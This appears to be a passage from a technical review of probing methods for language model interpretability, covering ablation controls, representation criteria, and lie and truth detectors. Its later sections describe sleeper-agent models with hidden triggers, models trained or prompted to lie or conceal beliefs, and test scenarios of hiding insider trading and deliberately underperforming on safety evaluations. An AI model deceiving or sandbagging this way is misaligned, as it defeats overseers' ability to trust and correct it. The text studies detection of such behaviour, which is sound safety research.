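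Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 evidence is stronger. In the feed-forward layers, patching changed the model's answer to the intended name in at most 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 solves 91.6% of the original sentences. They interpret this low rate as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had mainly measured shifts in the relative scores of the two names, which can be large without changing the answer.

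Both sides agree on the arithmetic, so a successful patch alone doesn't show that the model uses the direction. Researchers can also check whether activations along the direction vary between texts in normal runs, and whether the parts of the direction that vary also affect later layers.

### Interpreting an ablation

The meaning of an ablation result depends on whether a new probe can still predict the label afterwards.

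| New probe | Model's accuracy | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Still works | Falls | The model depends on the removed directions, but might manage with the label in another form |
| Still works | Unchanged | The test does not show whether the model uses the label |
| At chance | Falls much more than with random directions | The model needs something in the removed subspace |
| At chance | Unchanged | The model does not need the label in linear form at this layer |

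In the third case, the "something" might not be the label, because erasing part-of-speech information also erases whatever correlates with it, such as a word's position in the sentence. The result also doesn't show where the model computes the label, since an erasure at one layer removes information that earlier layers produced.

In the last case, the model may still use the label in a nonlinear form or recompute it later. Backup components may also take over. Makelov and colleagues cite work in which normally inactive components do this when researchers ablate another component, so a component can matter in normal use even if removing it has no visible effect.

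For a k-sparse probe, the corresponding test is to ablate the k neurons in the running model and train a new probe on the rest of the layer. The control should ablate k random neurons from the same layer, because some layers tolerate ablation better than others. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) used this kind of control for attention heads, the parallel units of an attention block. In a 51-million-parameter model trained to recall a code word, removing four selected heads lowered accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while removing four random heads from the same layer had no effect. Xu also recommends ablating all the heads in the layer to show the largest effect any selection could have.

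## From a probe score to a claim about the model

A researcher whose probe for false statements gets an AUC of 0.95 could report that the activations predict whether a statement is false, or that the model knows what is false. The second claim needs far more evidence. The table lists six claims that people make based on probes, from weakest to strongest, and what each assumes beyond the score.

| Claim | What it assumes | Evidence that would support it |
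|---|---|---|
| Some probe can predict the label | The score does not come from chance, a leak or memorising | New texts, shuffled labels, selectivity |
| A linear or k-sparse probe can predict it | A simple rule is enough | A probe of that kind, with neurons selected inside each training fold |
| The model encodes it at this layer or token | The activation adds to what the input words already reveal | A comparison with a probe that has the words |
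| The model uses it | Later layers depend on this information | Erasure or patching in the running model, with random controls |
| The model represents it | The signal stands for this property and not a related one | Edits that affect only this property, including edits that correct the model's errors |
| The model knows or believes it | The signal behaves like a belief | Consistent scores across topics and negations, and effects on what the model does |

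The order is not strictly logical. For example, a model can use a property that it encodes nonlinearly, even if no linear probe can predict it.

Claims about where a model represents a property depend heavily on the baseline. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) measured what a layer adds to the model's initial word vectors. Suppose a probe for part of speech has an average loss of 0.50 bits with the word vectors alone, 0.45 with the layer's activations alone, and 0.20 with both. The layer adds 0.30 bits to what the word vectors provide, presumably from context, whereas comparing the first two losses would suggest it adds only 0.05. By this measure, properties such as part of speech were accessible at deeper layers than earlier work had suggested.

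### Harding's criteria for representation

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns three criteria widely accepted by philosophers of cognitive science into tests that use probes. Harding describes the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a strict definition.

The information criterion requires that the activations carry information about the property. A probe that does well on new texts establishes this, because its average loss gives a lower bound:

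information ≥ H(Z) − average loss

With equal numbers of French and English texts, the uncertainty H(Z) about a text's language is 1 bit. A probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits therefore shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about it.

The use criterion requires that the model use information about the property to perform its task. To test this, researchers edit the activation so that probes become less certain about the property, while probes for other properties give nearly the same answers. They then check whether the model gets worse in the way they would expect if it had lost that information. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. If an edit that removes grammatical number changes this to 50% each, the model was using number. If "was" rises to 99% instead, the edit has probably damaged something else.

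Nobody knows exactly how a model's later layers decode a property. Harding therefore asks for an edit that works against every accurate probe that could plausibly resemble those layers. In practice, this means training several probes and checking the edit against all of them.

The misrepresentation criterion requires that the activation can represent the property incorrectly. Harding imagines a model that classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. Researchers could edit the activation until the probes label the word as a noun. If the model then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word.

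### Applying the criteria to the French neuron

The French neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found in Pythia easily meets the information criterion, since a probe on that neuron alone separates French from other languages. In the smallest model, zeroing the neuron mainly harmed predictions on French text, as one would expect if the model used it to recognise French.

However, Harding's use criterion calls for removing the information, and zeroing a neuron doesn't quite do that. Suppose the neuron is at 4 on French text and at 0 on English text, and the probe computes the probability of French as p = σ(2(x − 2)), where x is the neuron's activation. On a French text, the probe gives a 98% chance of French. Setting the neuron to 0 lowers this to 2%, so the probe now wrongly predicts English with the same confidence. To remove the information, researchers would have to set the neuron to 2, where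 p is 50%.

In the largest Pythia model, zeroing a French neuron had little effect. If other neurons also indicate French, a probe on those neurons still assigns French a high probability after the edit, so the experiment has not tested whether the model uses the information that the text is French.

The neuron also responds to French names in English text, so researchers could use these names to test for misrepresentation. They could set the neuron to its usual value for English text at such a name and check whether the model then better predicts the English words that follow. An improvement would suggest that the neuron had wrongly signalled French text. If the predictions got worse, the neuron would more likely represent something broader, such as French words in any text. Harding accepts that when no edit can separate two properties, there may be no fact about which one the model represents.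 A similar question applies to the "living room" latent, because it responded to the English phrase but not to its French translation.

Philosophers disagree about how much of this a representation requires. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses theories on which a state represents something by carrying information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. On such theories, probes are direct evidence of representation, and there is no special barrier to language models representing the world. But information in Fred Dretske's strict sense cannot be false, so a theory built on it does not allow for false representations.

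*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's criteria are relative to a task. A neuron might represent French when the model predicts the next word but not when it classifies reviews, which makes claims about representation less general. The paper also rejects her misrepresentation criterion, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. Whether or not the criterion belongs in a definition, testing for misrepresentation is useful in practice because it can distinguish "French text" from "French words".

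### Do monitors need more than decodability?

Monitoring only requires prediction, so a probe that reliably flags requests for attack code works as a monitor even if the model never uses the signal. Barez and colleagues defend this use of probes, but they say that probing alone cannot support claims about how a model works.

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues tested a detector on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave badly only when a trigger appeared, such as a prompt giving the year as 2024. To build it, they took the average activation for prompts in which the assistant admitted to doing something dangerous and subtracted the average for prompts in which it denied doing so. None of these prompts contained the trigger or the bad behaviour, but the resulting direction detected the triggered behaviour with an AUC above 0.99.

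MacDiarmid and colleagues think this worked because the trigger changed the activations so much that many directions would separate the two cases. If so, the result is encouraging for monitoring these particular models but weak evidence that the direction represents danger. It is also unclear whether the same detector would work on a model that learned to misbehave without such a conspicuous trigger.

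Barez and colleagues list auditing and early detection among the appropriate uses of probes, but not evaluating whether a model is safe. Flagging a conversation for review requires only that the probe's errors stay within known limits on the data it will monitor, but a claim that a model has no harmful goal also covers situations that nobody has tested.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) makes a similar distinction between a weak hope and a strong hope for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector can be one useful auditing tool among several, even if it responds to misbehaviour in general. The strong hope is that it can support statements such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with at least 95% probability".

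The argument for monitoring is sound but incomplete, because knowing why a probe works helps to predict when it will fail. The probe that separated human-written from AI-written text depends on full stops, so it will fail when the punctuation changes. A probe that depends on something the model needs for the harmful task may be harder to evade, though a causal test on one dataset does not guarantee this.

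### What a truth probe may detect instead

Truth is hard to probe for because many other properties correlate with it in ordinary data. In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann showed that probes trained to separate true from false statements failed on simple variations such as negated sentences. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, by Nimun Bajwa and Massimo Poesio, cites this result as a reason to rely on unfamiliar test data.

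Negated statements can show that a probe is measuring something other than truth. Let a be +1 if the main words of a statement belong together, as "Paris" and "France" do, and −1 if they do not. Let g be +1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. In this simple case, a statement is true if a·g = +1. If the training data contain no negations, a probe that only measures a makes no mistakes on them. But it is wrong on every negated statement, because it gives "Paris is not in France" the same high score as "Paris is in France".

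| What the probe may detect | Cases that separate it from truth or lying |
|---|---|
| Words that often occur together | Negated statements |
| What people commonly say | Popular misconceptions and surprising truths |
| The topic | True and false statements on every topic |
| An instruction to deceive | Honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt |
| Agreement with the user | Users who are right and users who are wrong |

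Even a probe that passes all these tests may detect truth without showing what the model believes. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four requirements: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Accuracy corresponds to Harding's information criterion. Coherence means that the scores fit together logically. For example, a coherent believer could not give a statement a 95% chance of being true and its negation a 90% chance. Uniformity means that the same probe works across subjects. The paper treats Harding's misrepresentation criterion as redundant for its purposes.

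### Instructed deception

A model can say something false because it is mistaken, so a lie detector has to track more than the truth of a statement. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They put true facts after a prompt that described the assistant as either honest or deceptive, and cut each fact short so that it could still end truthfully or falsely. The words of the answer were the same under both prompts, so they could not reveal the label. The tests included scenarios in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation.

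The study reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues replicated the work and found that the released code had set the threshold using individual token scores, although the probe judges each answer by its average token score. With the threshold corrected, the detection rate on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. The AUC on that dataset, which Bajwa and Poesio give as 0.964, does not depend on the threshold.

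Bajwa and Poesio trained similar probes on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, using 306 facts. Three of the five probes separated held-out examples of the same kind perfectly. The researchers then tried two new datasets that rule out different shortcuts:

- **AI Liar** has 54 examples. The question and answer are identical in each honest and deceptive pair, and only the description of the situation differs. The best probe had an AUC of 0.992.
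- **Roleplaying** has 742 examples. The situation and question are the same within each pair, and only the answer differs. The best probe had an AUC of 0.706.

The probes did well where the prompt determined the label, as it had in training, so they may have detected the situation described in the prompt more than deception itself. The 70-billion-parameter model's much higher score on Roleplaying suggests that model size matters too, as Bajwa and Poesio point out. But the answers in that dataset differ in wording, so a high score could partly reflect how dishonest answers are worded.

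The researchers also added the probes' directions to the running model's activations. On Roleplaying, the strongest positive push along the difference of class means closed about 35% of the gap between honest and deceptive transcripts in how the model answered the question "was the assistant being deceptive?" Yet the answers the model generated hardly became more or less deceptive. Another language model rated their deceptiveness on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average moved by at most 1.3 points from a baseline of 6.7. Nobody checked these ratings against human ones. The direction can affect how the model classifies a transcript, but the experiment gives little evidence that it controls deception.

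The same study trained probes for sycophancy, defined here as agreeing with a user's false claim. Of the negative examples in the data, 29% were honest agreements with a user who was right. A probe that detected only agreement would rank the other 71% of negatives below the positives and tie on the honest agreements, for an AUC of 0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855. The best probe reached 0.976 on familiar subjects and 0.879 on arithmetic. If honest agreements were equally common in the arithmetic data, agreement alone could explain most of the arithmetic score. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not test for this shortcut, which would require comparing scores on sycophantic and honest agreements.

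### Models trained to lie

Many tests of probes use models that have been prompted to lie. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, asked whether probes also work on models that have learned to lie in training. They define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, so good test cases are hard to find. A model trained to say that the sky is green might now believe it, or might have learned to give that answer automatically. The researchers found little evidence of hidden beliefs in most of the seven families of publicly available test models they examined.

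The researchers therefore trained 13 models of their own, based on two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. One kind believes that the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. It refers to her gender in its private reasoning, and it uses the feminine form "allée" when it translates "I went to the bakery" into French. The researchers removed examples whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. On new questions where gender mattered but nobody asked about it, models based on one Qwen version acted on the belief 60% of the time, and models based on the other did so 78% of the time.

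The researchers tested two probe designs, one from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and a new one that uses the model's activation at its yes-or-no answer to the question "did you lie?" Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Probe | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
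|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up question | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The earlier probe's AUC of 0.75 means that it still ranked many lies above honest answers, even though its balanced accuracy makes it look useless. Part of its failure therefore came from the threshold, which was set using ordinary conversations. The probe also failed when the researchers prompted a model, rather than trained it, to hide its belief about the user's gender. Its balanced accuracy there was 0.50, while the follow-up probe reached 0.85.

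A language model that read the private reasoning did best on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the selection of examples favoured it. More generally, to prove that a model is lying, researchers must find out what it believes, which is already a kind of lie detection. The test set can therefore contain only lies that at least one method can detect. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors fall far short of the strong hope but could still contribute to audits.

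### What forecasters leave unstated

Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe on the activations of an 8-billion-parameter model to predict whether its forecasts were correct, then compared the probe with the model's stated confidence. The calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and the share of correct answers, was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the stated confidence. When the stated confidence was 93%, the model was right only 70% of the time.

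In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, the probe and the model's stated confidence ranked forecasts equally well, both with an AUC of about 0.76, so the result does not establish that the activations contain knowledge the model withholds, as the title suggests they do. The probe also had the advantage of training on the outcomes of past forecasts. With the same data, one could correct the model's stated numbers, for instance by replacing 93% with 70%. In a separate experiment on mathematics, corrected confidence had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143) for one of the two models.

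Results on another model, GLM-4.5-Air, are better evidence of unstated information. The probe's AUC was 0.783, against 0.691 for the model's stated confidence. The advantage remained after the researchers removed cases where the model's reasoning already contained a probability. Rescaling the stated numbers cannot produce this advantage, because AUC depends only on their order, which rescaling leaves unchanged.

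Even so, the probe may detect easy questions instead of the model's confidence in its answer. The forecaster was right 86% to 94% of the time when the news articles in its prompt mentioned the correct answer, and 26% to 33% of the time when they did not. Knowing only whether the answer appeared would give an AUC of about 0.63, by a rough calculation from these figures and the overall accuracy of 37%. This could explain some, but not all, of the probe's performance.

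The researchers also removed one article at a time from the prompt. In 460 cases, this changed the forecast by more than five percentage points, and in 107 of these (23%), the written reasoning did not change beyond its normal variation. The probe's score moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of those 107 cases and in 83.6% of all 1,792 cases, which included 489 with a false article added.

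Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a lie detector for this reason. The result supports the narrower claim that activations reflect the effect of evidence the written reasoning does not mention. A model can leave out an influence without lying, since it may have no belief about what influenced it. One could also expect a correctness probe's output to change with the model's stated probability, because both estimate the chance that the forecast is right.

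### What success on new data adds

A random held-out sample contains the same shortcuts as the training data. Suppose every deceptive example contains an instruction to deceive and no honest example does. A probe that detects only the instruction has an AUC of 1 on the held-out sample, but 0.5 on data where both classes have the same instruction. If a probe still works on the new data, it must be using something other than the instruction, which makes the claim that it detects deception more credible.

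*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses this kind of test. It counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. Because the instruction is part of the definition, a probe could learn to detect the instruction instead of the lie. The study therefore also scores each probe on three other types of lie, although only one of its four models has data for all three.

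Testing a probe on new data rules out a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on that data. For example, a truth probe that works on geography, medicine and sport has passed a good test of whether it depends on the topic, but it could still be detecting what people commonly say unless the test includes popular misconceptions. Wrong labels can also undermine the test. Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check one widely used dataset of lies told under pressure, and the model's output contradicted the supposedly correct answer in 34% of the examples labelled as lies.

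A probe's success on new data still does not show that the model uses the signal, because the probe could predict truth perfectly in every domain and language from a by-product that no later layer uses. Whether the model uses the signal depends on how the activation affects the output, which the probe's accuracy at predicting labels does not measure.

### What a failed probe shows

An activation may still contain the information even if a probe does no better than guessing. In the negation example, suppose the activation contains a and g but not their product. The activation determines whether each statement is true, but if all four combinations are equally common, a linear probe on a and g does no better than guessing. A small nonlinear probe could solve the task, but it would be computing the product itself.

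The signal may also be at another layer or token, or the training data may contain too few positives. If one text in 10,000 has the property, a random sample of 5,000 texts has a 61% chance of containing none.

Small test sets make null results even weaker. With 200 balanced test examples, the 95% margin of error around an accuracy of 50% is about seven percentage points, so a probe with a true accuracy of 55% could score only 50%. With 2,000 examples, the margin shrinks to about two points, and the same probe would be very unlikely to score that low.

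To make a null result informative, researchers have to show that their method would have found the signal if it had been there. One way is to plant a signal by adding a small vector to the activations of the positive examples, then find the smallest vector that the whole pipeline detects in, say, 80% of runs. The planted signal should be as rare as the real one and occur at similar tokens. If the pipeline detects it reliably but finds nothing for the real label, a linear signal of that size at the tested layers is unlikely.

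A planted vector may not resemble what a model learns, so models with a known training history are a better check where they exist. For benchmark contamination, Braun proposes training models on the test questions 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 times. The method's detection floor is the smallest number of repetitions it detects in 80% of tests. A null result then means any exposure was probably below that floor, at least for models similar to the ones used for calibration.

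In simulations, Braun's method had 80% power to detect a rise of only one to two percentage points in probe accuracy between the input and the best layer. Yet it found nothing even in the deliberately contaminated models. Either the method missed the trace of contamination, or seeing the questions left no linear trace in those models. Braun leaves open whether language models encode familiarity with a text, and a null result from this method on a model with an unknown history would not be evidence that its training data were clean.
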